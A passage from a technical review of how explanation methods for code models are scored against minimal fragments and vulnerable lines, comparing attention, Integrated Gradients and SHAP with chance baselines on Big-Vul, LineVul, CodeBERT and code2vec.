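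The chance level hardly changes with function length if the share of vulnerable lines stays the same. At Big-Vul's median share of 7%, it is 53% for a function of 100 lines and 52% for one of 300. It depends far more on the share itself, and for long functions it is close to 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is that share. In the middle half of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions, *p* ranges from 2.5 to 20%, so the chance level ranges from about 22 to 89%. The published accuracies in "Results on vulnerable lines" would be much easier to judge next to a random ranking of the same functions. Fu and Tantithamthavorn include CppCheck, a conventional code checker, but no random ranking.

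The number of false alarms ranked above the first vulnerable line is usually called initial false alarm, or IFA. A random ranking averages (*L* − *v*)/(*v* + 1) false alarms. In the 30-line function with two vulnerable lines, that is 9.3, with a median of 8. IFA can still separate good rankings from bad ones in short functions, where top-10 accuracy can't. IFA values aren't always comparable across papers, because *Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers* (2023) divides the count by the total number of instances. An IFA of 0.006 in that paper means 0.6% of the total, which can be several lines in a long list.

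Top-k accuracy and IFA both depend only on the first hit. If a flaw involves an allocation and a later copy, a method gets full credit for finding either one. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) therefore also reports the mean average rank, which accounts for all vulnerable lines.

Some systems flag a set of lines without ranking them. *MetaVul* (2026) scores such sets by precision (the share of flagged lines that are vulnerable), recall (the share of vulnerable lines that are flagged) and hit rate (the share of functions with at least one correctly flagged line). Flagging more lines can raise recall and hit rate but never lower them, so their chance levels depend on how many lines a system flags. In *Predicting Defective Lines Using a Model-Agnostic Technique* (2020), the LINE-DP method found 61% of the defective lines in the median release.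 It also flagged 47% of the clean lines, and flagging lines at random at that rate would have found about 47% of the defective ones.

### From token scores to line scores

All these line measures depend on how the token scores in a line are combined. The usual choice is the sum, which favours long lines. For example, a line of 20 tokens scoring 0.01 each totals 0.20 and outranks a line of four tokens scoring 0.04 each, which totals 0.16. With the mean or the maximum, the shorter line ranks higher, at 0.04 against 0.01.

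The mean has the opposite bias. If a 20-token line has one decisive token with a score of 0.80 and the rest have zero, its mean is 0.04, so a line containing only a closing bracket with a score of 0.05 would outrank it. The maximum ranks these two lines correctly, but it ignores all the other tokens in a line and can drop when the tokenizer splits an important name into pieces that share the credit.

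*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) compares the sum with the maximum for scoring whole examples in a language model's prompt, and finds the same overall trend with both. This is mild evidence that the choice may not matter much, but it is likely to matter more for code, because lines of code probably vary more in length than examples in a prompt.

Summing token scores within each line also raises the top-k coverage of a method that has no information about the model. If every token gets a random positive score, long lines tend to rank first and lines with a single bracket last. Suppose ten of the 30 lines in the earlier example contain only a bracket and neither vulnerable line is among them. A method that ranks those ten last and shuffles the others has a 76% chance of a hit in the top ten, compared with 56% for a fully random ranking of lines.

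A fair control should therefore give random scores to tokens and combine them in the same way as the real scores. The random baseline for LINE-DP starts from tokens, flagging every line that contains one of the 20 tokens with the highest random scores. Ranking lines by their number of tokens would be a simpler control, and any attribution method worth using to find vulnerable lines should beat it.

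### Effort over a whole test set

Two of Fu and Tantithamthavorn's measures put the lines of many functions into one list. Recall at 1% of lines is the share of all vulnerable lines that an analyst finds by reading the first 1% of the test set, about 5,000 of its 504,886 lines. Effort for 20% recall is the share of the test set the analyst has to read to find 20% of the vulnerable lines. Higher recall and lower effort are better.

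*Predicting Line-Level Defects by Capturing Code Contexts with Hierarchical Transformers* is one of the few papers to state a chance level. If defective lines are spread evenly, random guessing finds 20% of them in 20% of the lines, and needs 20% of the lines to find 20% of them. By the same reasoning, a random ordering would have 1% recall at 1% of lines.

That baseline is too low for attribution methods on Big-Vul, because Fu and Tantithamthavorn rank only the lines of functions that the detector flags. About 0.88% of all lines in the dataset are vulnerable. If a perfect detector flags exactly the vulnerable functions, and 7% of their lines are vulnerable, the flagged functions hold 0.88/7, or 12.6%, of all lines. Ranking those lines at random gives a recall of about 8% at 1% of all lines and an effort of about 2.5% for 20% recall. Most of the reduction in effort then comes from the detector,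 before any attribution method ranks a line. Comparing methods on the same detector is still fair, but the scores reflect line ranking less than they appear to.

A pooled list also ranks lines from different functions together, so the ranking depends on the scale of each function's scores. In LineVul, every function has the same total attention, because the software pads all inputs to 512 tokens and each row of weights sums to 1. A line in a short function should therefore tend to get a higher score than a line in a long one. A single vulnerable line also makes up a larger share of a short function. Together, these effects could improve attention's results even if it ranked the lines within each function at random. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation* (2025) describes its recall measure in terms of the top 20%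 of lines in a file, which avoids the problem.

### Line coverage rate

Cheng and colleagues measure how much of the reference set a method finds, without requiring all of it. If *S* is the set of selected tokens and *V* is the set of tokens in the labelled lines,

line coverage rate = |*S* ∩ *V*| / |*V*|.

For detectors that work on graphs, *S* and *V* contain nodes instead of tokens. Cheng and colleagues select the top one, three, five or seven tokens or nodes and compute the rate separately for the lines that trigger a flaw and the lines that a fix changes. On average, a random selection of *k* out of *n* tokens covers *k*/*n* of the reference set, whatever the set's size.

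The measure also has a ceiling. If the labelled lines contain 30 tokens, seven selected tokens can cover at most 23% of them. Cheng and colleagues calculate the chance level by averaging five random selections per sample, and the ceiling by assuming that every selected token lies in a labelled line. For three detectors that read Big-Vul code as a sequence of tokens, seven randomly selected tokens covered 3 to 5% of the tokens in the fixed lines, and the ceiling was 23 to 30%. With a chance level of 5% and a ceiling of 30%, a score of 10% is a fifth of the way from chance to the best possible score.

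### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues propose Detection Alignment, which uses the sizes of the line scores as well as their order. After rescaling, each line *l* has a relevance *r*ₗ between 0 and 1. Its label *g*ₗ is 1 if the line is vulnerable and 0 otherwise. The measure is a Jaccard index, the size of an overlap divided by the size of a union, for sets to which a line can partly belong:

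Detection Alignment = Σ min(*r*ₗ, *g*ₗ) / Σ max(*r*ₗ, *g*ₗ).

Because the labels are only 0 or 1, this score equals the relevance on the vulnerable lines divided by the sum of the number of vulnerable lines and the relevance on all other lines. In one of Pintore and colleagues' examples, a function has one vulnerable line, a `strcpy` call that can overflow a buffer. CodeBERT flagged the function, but attention assigned most of the relevance to other lines, so the score was only 0.3538/8.3921, or 0.042.

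The vulnerable line always counts as 1 in that denominator, so the other lines have a combined relevance of 7.39. If the `strcpy` line had the highest possible relevance and nothing else changed, the score would be only 1/8.39, or 0.12, even though the ranking would be perfect. Detection Alignment therefore penalizes methods that spread relevance over many lines. In a 30-line function with two vulnerable lines at relevance 1, the score is 0.42 if all other lines have 0.1, and 0.125 if they have 0.5. Top-k accuracy would be the same in both cases.

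A flat map, which gives every line a relevance of 1, scores exactly the share of lines that are vulnerable. When that share is 7%, a flat map scores 0.07 and a map of random relevances between 0 and 1 scores about 0.065. The average for flat maps over Big-Vul must be above 0.07, because a quarter of the vulnerable functions have a share of at least 20%. A flat map also scores higher than a map that puts all its relevance on a single wrong line, which scores zero.

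Two other features of the test lower the scores for reasons unrelated to the attribution method. Vulnerable functions that the detector misses count as zero, so the average partly reflects the detector's recall. Pintore and colleagues also had to cut 426 of their 1,055 vulnerable functions to 510 tokens, and a flawed line after the cut can't receive any relevance.

### Deletion tests

Another family of measures needs no reference set. Researchers delete the tokens that a method ranks highest, or keep only those, and see what the model does. *ERASER* (2019) introduced the two standard versions. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's probability for its original prediction and *T* the top-ranked tokens. Then

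comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *T*), and

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*T* alone).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because removing the important tokens should lower the prediction's probability a lot, while keeping only those tokens should lower it little. Researchers usually average over several cut-offs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of tokens. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses one to five tokens for short texts and 1 to 5% for long ones. It also replaces probabilities with their logarithms, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

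*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) records only whether the predicted label changes, which is close to the sufficiency and necessity tests for minimal fragments. Applying those tests directly to a method's top tokens would credit the method for any fragment that passes both, whereas full coverage credits it only for the one the search returned.

The two measures can favour different explanations. In the `addItem` function, the log statement does very well on sufficiency because the model can predict the name from it alone, but badly on comprehensiveness because deleting it barely changes the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations.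 Infidelity treats the sum of the deleted features' scores as a prediction of the drop in output, and averages the squared error over many deletions.

The result depends on which deletions go into that average. For example, in the toy model min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), Integrated Gradients gives each token 0.5, and gradient times input gives each 0. Deleting either token alone leaves the output at 1, so over single deletions Integrated Gradients has an error of 0.25 and gradient times input has an error of 0. Adding the deletion of both tokens to the average reverses the ranking, with errors of 0.17 for Integrated Gradients and 0.33 for gradient times input.

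A fair comparison also has to delete the same amount of text for each method. Huang and Chan examined soft versions of the two tests, which keep or remove each token at random with a probability equal to its attribution score, so methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores also did better on the soft sufficiency test, with 0.132 against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients (higher is better in this version).

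The corrected test, which Huang and Chan also used for Grad-ELLM, raises each method's scores to a power that gives all methods the same average. Random scores then do worse on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness they still tie with Integrated Gradients on Mistral, at 0.499 each over five datasets. Without the random scores for comparison, 0.499 might have looked like a good result. Most methods beat random scores only when the target share of tokens was above about half.

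Deletion tests also share the out-of-distribution problem of minimal fragments. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this by adding a component that detects cut-down inputs and changes the model's output only for those. On one dataset, the combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency score of randomly chosen tokens rose from −0.16 to 0.50, while the model's F1 score on its task stayed at 58.2. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it shows that a high score can come entirely from the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur in use.

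For vulnerability detectors, Cheng and colleagues call the drop in the predicted probability of a flaw "fidelity". For graph models, they measure this drop after removing the selected nodes (fidelity+) and after keeping only those nodes (fidelity−). They rely mainly on fidelity+ because random selections did well on fidelity−. However, fidelity+ agreed poorly with line coverage. On two graph detectors, for example, DeepLIFT had the highest fidelity+ of five methods but covered fewer of the lines that trigger the flaw than random selection did.

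An attribution method can have low line coverage because the detector relies on something other than the flaw. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues take all the deletions that flip a detector's verdict from vulnerable to safe and compute the share that touch none of the labelled lines. The higher this share, the more likely it is that the low coverage comes from the detector rather than the attribution method.

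## Results against minimal fragments

In the WheaCha preprint, Wang and colleagues used their minimal fragments to compare Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention, and attention covered far more fragments than the other two. They posted the first version in February 2021 and the last in July 2022.

The July 2022 version reports results for code2vec, seq-GNN, GGNN and CodeBERT, and uses all-zero embeddings as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The top 10% of features contain the whole minimal fragment in 38 to 53% of programs when ranked by attention, 2 to 8% when ranked by Integrated Gradients and 4 to 6% when ranked by SHAP. For the top 90% of features, the ranges are 60 to 69% for attention, 23 to 30% for Integrated Gradients and 55 to 74% for SHAP, which scores higher than attention on three of the four models.

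### Full coverage by model

An earlier version of the preprint has two other models in place of GGNN. Code2seq, a successor to code2vec, writes a function's name word by word, and the extreme summarizer is a convolutional network with attention that reads only tokens. CodeBERT wrote a short description of each function, while the other four models predicted its name. The table gives the percentage of programs whose whole fragment was in the top N%.

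| Model | Method | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Attention | 52.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| code2vec | SHAP | 4.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 55.2 |
| code2vec | Integrated Gradients | 8.2 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| code2seq | Attention | 35.0 | 40.0 | 43.5 | 49.9 | 56.4 |
| code2seq | SHAP | 3.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 48.6 |
| code2seq | Integrated Gradients | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 23.0 |
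| seq-GNN | Attention | 41.4 | 45.8 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 60.1 |
| seq-GNN | SHAP | 6.1 | 9.3 | 12.0 | 38.2 | 100.0 |
| seq-GNN | Integrated Gradients | 1.7 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 17.9 | 25.5 |
| Extreme summarizer | Attention | 35.7 | 40.5 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| Extreme summarizer | SHAP | 10.4 | 24.8 | 32.1 | 35.0 | 73.8 |
| Extreme summarizer | Integrated Gradients | 12.1 | 16.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| CodeBERT | Attention | 42.0 | 48.4 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
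| CodeBERT | SHAP | 6.2 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 27.3 | 73.6 |
| CodeBERT | Integrated Gradients | 6.2 | 10.3 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 29.5 |

Attention leads on every model up to the top 70% cut-off, and its relative lead is largest at the strictest cut-off. It improves little after that, and on code2vec it gains only 17 percentage points between the top 10% and the top 90% of features. SHAP usually does a little better than Integrated Gradients, but on code2vec it is behind until the last cut-off.

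SHAP's score of 100% on seq-GNN looks wrong. It would mean that in nearly 20,000 programs, no fragment token ranked in the last 10%, although 62% of the programs had at least one in the last 30%. The July 2022 version has no SHAP score above 74%, so the seq-GNN score must have changed between versions.

### Comparison with a random ranking

Wang and colleagues give no chance level. A rough estimate for a fragment of *m* tokens at top 90% is 0.9 to the power of *m*. The fragments in this test average 9.4 tokens for code2vec and 8.2 for seq-GNN, and CodeBERT's average 6.8 in the July 2022 version. The same formula with 0.5 or 0.7 gives the other chance levels in this table:

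| Model | Integrated Gradients, top 50% | Chance | Integrated Gradients, top 70% | Chance | Integrated Gradients, top 90% | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 13.9% | 0.1% | 21.7% | 3.5% | 27.9% | 37% |
| seq-GNN | 10.2% | 0.3% | 17.9% | 5.4% | 25.5% | 42% |
| CodeBERT | 13.1% | 0.9% | 20.9% | 8.8% | 29.5% | 49% |

The estimates of chance coverage at top 50% are too low because they use average fragment lengths, and the true figures could be several percent. This matters much less at top 90%. A random ranking there would cover 56% of an equal mix of two-token and ten-token fragments in 60-token programs, while a calculation from the average length would give 52%. In very short functions, chance coverage is a few points lower than the formula gives.

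Integrated Gradients therefore beats a random ranking at top 50% and top 70% but does worse than random at top 90%. Attention beats a random ranking at every cut-off, though on the extreme summarizer its score at top 90% is 50%, close to the chance level of about 45%. SHAP is also above chance at top 90%.

### Where the missed tokens rank

Besides full coverage, Wang and colleagues measured the average percentage of a fragment's tokens that each method covered. For a random ranking, this equals the percentage of tokens selected.

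| Method and model | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Attention, CodeBERT | 62.0 | 70.7 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 82.9 |
| SHAP, CodeBERT | 17.0 | 31.4 | 40.2 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, CodeBERT | 23.8 | 31.3 | 34.5 | 46.6 | 55.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, code2vec | 27.6 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 40.9 | 50.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, seq-GNN | 12.0 | 21.0 | 35.8 | 42.0 | 48.1 |

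The 90% of a program's tokens that Integrated Gradients ranks highest include only about half of the fragment tokens. The other half are in the lowest-ranked tenth, where a random ranking would put 10% of them.

The misses are also concentrated in certain programs. On CodeBERT, Integrated Gradients covers the whole fragment in 29.5% of programs at top 90%. Its average coverage over all programs is 55.2%, so in the remaining programs it covers about 36% of the fragment on average and leaves almost two thirds in the bottom tenth of the ranking. For a seven-token fragment, that is four or five tokens, and the bottom tenth of a function as long as `addItem` holds only five. Integrated Gradients seems to rank the whole fragment fairly high in some programs and most of it last in others. That would explain how, at top 50%, it can cover more whole fragments than a random ranking but fewer fragment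 tokens.

SHAP's top 90% of tokens on CodeBERT include 94.5% of the fragment tokens, so nearly all fragment tokens must have had a score. Missing scores, which occur for brackets in models that read only the syntax tree, are therefore unlikely to explain the misses. Large negative scores could explain them by putting tokens at the bottom of the ranking, but such scores would be odd for tokens whose removal changes the prediction.

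SHAP tends to rank fragment tokens low but not last. On CodeBERT, it places 38% of them between 70% and 90% of the way down the ranking, a band that holds only a fifth of all tokens. SHAP therefore overtakes attention so late that it makes little practical difference, since an explanation that includes 90% of a program isn't useful. By contrast, attention ranks 62% of the fragment tokens in the top tenth but leaves 17% in the bottom tenth, more than a random ranking would.

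### Gaps in the comparison

Wang and colleagues limited the main test to the 79,208 programs from their brute-force check, so that an attribution method wouldn't lose credit for finding a smaller fragment that their own search had missed. There were 21,324 programs for code2vec, 18,105 for code2seq, 19,751 for seq-GNN and 20,028 for the extreme summarizer. The July 2022 version lists the same four models in its table of verified programs, but its comparison replaces code2seq and the extreme summarizer with GGNN and CodeBERT. The table was probably carried over from the earlier version. If so, only 41,075 of the verified programs belong to models in the later comparison, and the GGNN and CodeBERT results were not checked by brute force. This alone is unlikely to change how the methods rank, because the check never found a smaller fragment.

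The attention scores for GGNN are a bigger problem, because GGNN as first published has no attention layer and the preprint doesn't explain where the scores come from. Wang and colleagues may have added a layer or used a later variant of the network. Until that is known, GGNN's results can't count as evidence for attention. The preprint's earlier version has less of this problem, since code2vec, code2seq, the extreme summarizer and CodeBERT all have attention built in.

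Attention's scores at top 10% are also surprisingly high. Half of code2vec's fragments in this test had eight or more tokens, and half of its functions had five statements or fewer. The `addItem` function has 51 tokens, or about seven or eight per statement. At that rate, a five-statement function has 35 to 40 tokens, and its top 10% is about four tokens. Only the smallest fragments fit in four tokens, so even a perfect ranking would probably cover well under half of the fragments, but attention reportedly covered 52.5%.

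For attention on code2vec, the 10% may refer to paths rather than tokens, because code2vec assigns its attention weights to paths. A function with 20 leaves can have 190 paths. A random tenth of those paths, which is 19, would touch all eight leaves of an eight-leaf fragment about a third of the time, whereas a tenth of the leaves is only two, too few to cover the fragment. If Wang and colleagues selected paths for attention and tokens for the other methods, this difference would explain much of attention's lead on code2vec.

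On CodeBERT, attention scores 42% and the other methods score 6% each. Paths can't explain this lead, because CodeBERT reads plain tokens. But 42% is also a high score. The functions that Rabin and colleagues sampled from Java-large, one of the datasets used for CodeBERT, average 76 tokens. The top 10% of tokens in a function of that length is seven or eight tokens, about the size of a typical fragment, so to score 42%, attention would have to cover most of the fragments small enough to fit.

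### Evidence that the fragments matter

Wang and colleagues also moved fragments into other programs to test whether the models rely on them. They chose a target name, took the fragment from a function with that name, and inserted it into a different function behind a condition that never holds. The added code never runs, so the function still does the same thing. If the model then predicts the target name, the fragment has a strong effect even inside a complete, unrelated function.

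For code2vec, this attack succeeded 91% of the time on average over ten target names, compared with 39% for DAMP, an earlier attack that uses gradients to choose its edits. After Wang and colleagues retrained the model to resist attacks, the rates fell to 59% and 7%. The inserted fragments worked almost every time for `init`, `load` and `run`, but only 13% of the time for `isEmpty` after retraining. These results weaken the objection that fragments work only because the model has never seen such short inputs. They don't show that the model uses only the fragment, and a successful attack with one fragment is little evidence of how the original function's other tokens should rank.

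The version of the paper presented at the programming conference OOPSLA in October 2023 adds a user study. Participants tried to identify faulty models, such as those that were trained on wrong labels or had learned a spurious correlation from biased data. They were far more accurate with minimal fragments than with Integrated Gradients, SHAP, SIVAND or counterfactual explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, by Cito, Dillig and colleagues, describes the last of these as the smallest changes to a program that make the model change its prediction.

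This study doesn't use fragments as the right answer, so it is more independent evidence of their value than the coverage scores are. Part of their advantage may still come from the format, because a fragment is a short piece of code with a definite end, whereas users must decide how far down a ranking to read.

The OOPSLA paper's abstract doesn't list attention among the methods in the user study or the coverage test. Wang and colleagues may still have kept the attention comparison, because the earlier preprint's abstract left it out too, although attention had come first. But there is no sign that users with attention scores would have done better than those with SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

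### SIVAND's results for attention

Rabin and colleagues' measurements are more favourable to attention than their wording suggests. They write that code2vec's attention-based explanations "only poorly correlate with essential tokens", which seems to contradict attention's good results.

SIVAND first shrank each program to a fragment that kept the prediction. If the fragment had *k* tokens, the overlap was the share of them that were also among the *k* tokens with the most attention in the original program. Because code2vec and code2seq put attention on paths, nodes were taken from the highest-weighted paths, in order, until there were *k* different ones. The method-naming results come from 1,000 functions that both models named correctly. The variable-misuse results come from a transformer tested on 2,000 functions, half of them with a bug.

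| Model | Average overlap | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 64.0% | 21.4% | 93.3% |
| code2seq | 72.6% | 36.8% | 95.0% |
| Transformer | 85.9% | 41.7% | 100% |

Rabin and colleagues don't give a chance level either. SIVAND left about 38% of the tokens for code2vec and 39% for code2seq, so the same number of tokens picked at random would overlap by about those percentages. Attention does clearly better than that but is far from a perfect match. The transformer's 86% is harder to judge, because SIVAND had to keep every occurrence of the variables in the function. If attention simply favoured variable names, it would score well whether or not those names affected the prediction.

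These results are compatible with attention coming first in Wang and colleagues' test. Rabin and colleagues didn't test Integrated Gradients or SHAP, so "poorly" describes how well attention matches the fragments, not how it compares with other methods. The overlap figures are also close to Wang and colleagues' token coverage for attention on CodeBERT, which is 71% at top 30% and 74% at top 50%. Both groups found that attention picks out most of the relevant tokens but misses a substantial minority. At top 50%, it leaves 48% of CodeBERT's fragments incomplete.

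The two reference sets also differ. SIVAND's fragments only have to be sufficient, not necessary. For code2vec and code2seq, the shortened program must also still parse, so SIVAND has to keep some brackets and keywords. Low attention weights on those tokens may be correct, in which case the 64% for code2vec understates how well attention does.

### Later work

No one seems to have replicated Wang and colleagues' comparison as of December 2026. The closest recent work, by Vitale and colleagues, doesn't use minimal fragments. To test FeatureSHAP, they add text to a prompt, confirm that the model's output stays the same, and check that the added text gets a low score. This test can detect when a method credits irrelevant input, but not when it ranks the decisive tokens last, which is the failure that matters most here.

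## Results on vulnerable lines

Attention also came first in the best-known comparison on vulnerable lines, but by a much smaller margin than on minimal fragments. The reference set consists of the lines that a security fix changed, so a low score can result from flaws in the detector as well as in the method. Later studies suggest that the detector is the main cause of low scores.

### The LineVul comparison

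Fu and Tantithamthavorn ran this comparison in 2022 on LineVul, their CodeBERT-based detector. On the Big-Vul test set, LineVul caught 86% of the vulnerable functions, and 97% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. For each correctly flagged function, they ranked the lines by attention and by five other attribution methods. One of these was Layer Integrated Gradients, which applies Integrated Gradients at a chosen layer of the network, usually the embeddings. The figures come from bar charts:

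| Method | Top-10 accuracy | Recall at 1% of lines | Effort for 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 65% | 24% | 0.75% |
| Saliency | 58% | 13% | 1.51% |
| DeepLIFT | 57% | 13% | 1.51% |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 57% | 13% | 1.51% |
| Layer Integrated Gradients | 53% | 19% | 1.06% |
| GradientSHAP | 52% | 13% | 1.60% |
| CppCheck (conventional code checker) | 15% | 4% | 13% |

Attention's top-10 accuracy is 7 to 13 percentage points higher than that of the other attribution methods. A 7-point difference is about 60 of the roughly 900 functions tested, which is more than sampling error would usually produce. Short functions make the difference smaller, because when a vulnerable function has fewer than ten lines, any ranking places a vulnerable line in the top ten. In Big-Vul, 17% of vulnerable functions are this short. If the test set has the same share, these functions add 17 points to every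 method's score, and on the longer functions attention found a vulnerable line in about 58% of cases, compared with 42 to 49% for the other methods.

A random ranking might do about as well as those other methods. Chance levels range from about 22 to 89% for the middle half of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions, which suggests an average of roughly 55%. The comparison is a little unfair to the attribution methods, because a random ranking of the whole function could find a flawed line beyond CodeBERT's 512-token limit.

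The false-alarm counts suggest that the methods do better than chance on lines within the detector's 512-token limit. An analyst reads a median of one harmless line before the first vulnerable one with attention, and three or four with the other attribution methods. A median of four means that at least half the functions have a vulnerable line among the first five, yet only 52 to 58% have one among the first ten, so reading five more lines adds very few hits. This may be because the flaw in many of the remaining functions lies beyond the token limit, or because the false-alarm count leaves those functions out.

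When the lines of all functions are ranked by attention in one list, the top 1% contains 24% of the vulnerable lines, compared with about 8% when the flagged functions' lines are ranked randomly. Roughly one in five lines in attention's top 1% would be vulnerable.

Layer Integrated Gradients comes second on both pooled measures, but among the attribution methods only GradientSHAP has a lower top-10 accuracy. It may rank the flaw very high in some functions and miss it in others, as it seemed to do with minimal fragments. Its scores may also be easier to compare across functions. Fu and Tantithamthavorn don't state which baseline input or how many steps they used, so Integrated Gradients may be able to do better than 53% here.

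In Fu and Tantithamthavorn's results, attention was the best of these methods at finding the changed lines for one detector on one dataset. They recommend attention for explaining transformers in general, which goes further than these results support.

### Detection Alignment on nine detectors

Pintore and colleagues tested more detectors. They trained CodeBERT, LineVul and a small version of CodeT5 on each of three datasets, then tested all nine detectors on Big-Vul. Devign, the second training set, consists of functions from security-related commits, but only about 24% of its "vulnerable" labels are correct. PrimeVul, the third, is a newer collection designed to avoid duplicates and wrong labels. LineVul trained on PrimeVul detected almost nothing, so it has no scores in this table of Detection Alignment:

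| Training set and detector | F1 score | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul, CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Big-Vul, LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| Big-Vul, CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign, CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign, LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
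| Devign, CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul, CodeBERT | 0.17 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| PrimeVul, CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 0.0062 |

For models trained on Big-Vul or Devign, first-layer attention scores highest in five of six cases, and Integrated Gradients scores highest in the sixth. Last-layer attention scores lower than first-layer attention in all six cases and lower than Integrated Gradients in four, so attention's advantage depends on which layer is used.

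Even the first layer's lead means little, because an uninformative flat map could score about as well. Judging by the quartiles for the share of vulnerable lines in Big-Vul (2.5, 7 and 20%), a flat map would average at least 0.074 if the detector flagged every vulnerable function, and probably more than 0.10. Pintore and colleagues don't report this baseline, and their scores of 0.08 to 0.14 could all be close to it.

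Detection Alignment penalizes spread-out relevance, so small differences in score can also arise when the ranking of lines stays the same. Suppose a function has 20 lines, and the only vulnerable line has a relevance of 0.5. Detection Alignment is 0.104 if each of the other lines has a relevance of 0.2, and rises to 0.130 if each has 0.15. That difference is larger than attention's lead over Integrated Gradients in four of the five cases where attention leads.

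The three detectors trained on Devign are another reason for doubt. Their F1 scores on Big-Vul are 0.10 to 0.13, while flagging every function would score about 0.11, since 1,055 of the 18,864 test functions are vulnerable. They can hardly tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, yet their alignment is about as high as that of the two detectors with F1 scores above 0.9. Flagging nearly every function may even raise their alignment, because the measure gives a zero for each vulnerable function a detector misses.

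Missed functions can't fully explain the near-zero scores after training on PrimeVul. To reach an F1 score of 0.17, CodeBERT must have detected at least 9% of the vulnerable functions, or about 98. But an average score of 0.00004 over 1,055 functions adds up to only about 0.05, and Pintore and colleagues' `strcpy` example alone scores 0.042. Attention would have had to give almost no relevance to the vulnerable lines in nearly all of those 98 functions, which is hard to believe. The F1 score may come from a different test set, or one of the two figures may be wrong.

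Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely mostly on harmless lines. In the `strcpy` example, much of the relevance went to a `memcpy` call a few lines further down. The detector was trained on Devign, where `memcpy` occurs in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable samples and `strcpy` in only 36. Pintore and colleagues suggest that it learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but the counts would be better evidence if they were compared with counts for safe functions, where `memcpy` may also be far more common than `strcpy`.

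### Influential tokens outside the fixed lines

Cheng and colleagues offer better evidence on whether the detector or the attribution method is at fault, because they measure fidelity as well as line coverage. They tested ten explanation methods, five on token-based detectors and five on graph-based ones. The methods include SHAP but not attention or Integrated Gradients, and none of the seven detectors is a transformer.

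The table shows their results averaged over the three token-based detectors when each method selects seven tokens. "Drop" is the fall in the predicted probability of a flaw, which is their measure of fidelity, and "coverage" is the line coverage rate for the fixed lines.

| Method | Drop, Big-Vul | Coverage, Big-Vul | Drop, SARD | Coverage, SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.19 | 6% | 0.59 | 25% |
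| LIME | 0.26 | 4% | 0.72 | 20% |
| Gradient times input | 0.17 | 3% | 0.64 | 20% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.19 | 3% | 0.67 | 19% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.15 | 4% | 0.42 | 19% |
| Random selection | 0.01 | 4% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Highest possible coverage | | 27% | | 85% |

On Big-Vul, altering the selected tokens lowers the probability at least ten times as much as altering random ones, so all five methods find tokens that influence the detector. But those tokens are hardly more likely than random ones to be in the lines that the fix changed. The simplest explanation is that the detectors rely mainly on something other than those lines, although wrong labels in Big-Vul probably contribute. SHAP has the best coverage on both datasets, but its score on Big-Vul is only about a tenth of the way from chance to the maximum.

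The graph-based methods were less consistent. On SARD, GNN-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for graph networks, covered 82% of the fixed lines for one detector with seven nodes, but far fewer for the other three. On Big-Vul, all five graph methods covered fewer fixed lines than random selection did for two of the four detectors.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the detectors themselves. They repaired 100 vulnerable programs from each of six groups in SARD by hand, in ways that did not occur in the training data. The seven detectors recognized only 10 to 32% of the repaired programs as safe, which was 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on the original fixes. The detectors had apparently learned what the usual fixes look like rather than what makes a program unsafe.

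One detector, DeepWuKong, had also learned to rely on an inconsistency in the preprocessing. This step replaced variable names with numbered placeholders, but sometimes numbered the same variable differently in the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code. When Cheng and colleagues changed the order of the variables in one example, DeepWuKong misclassified both versions.

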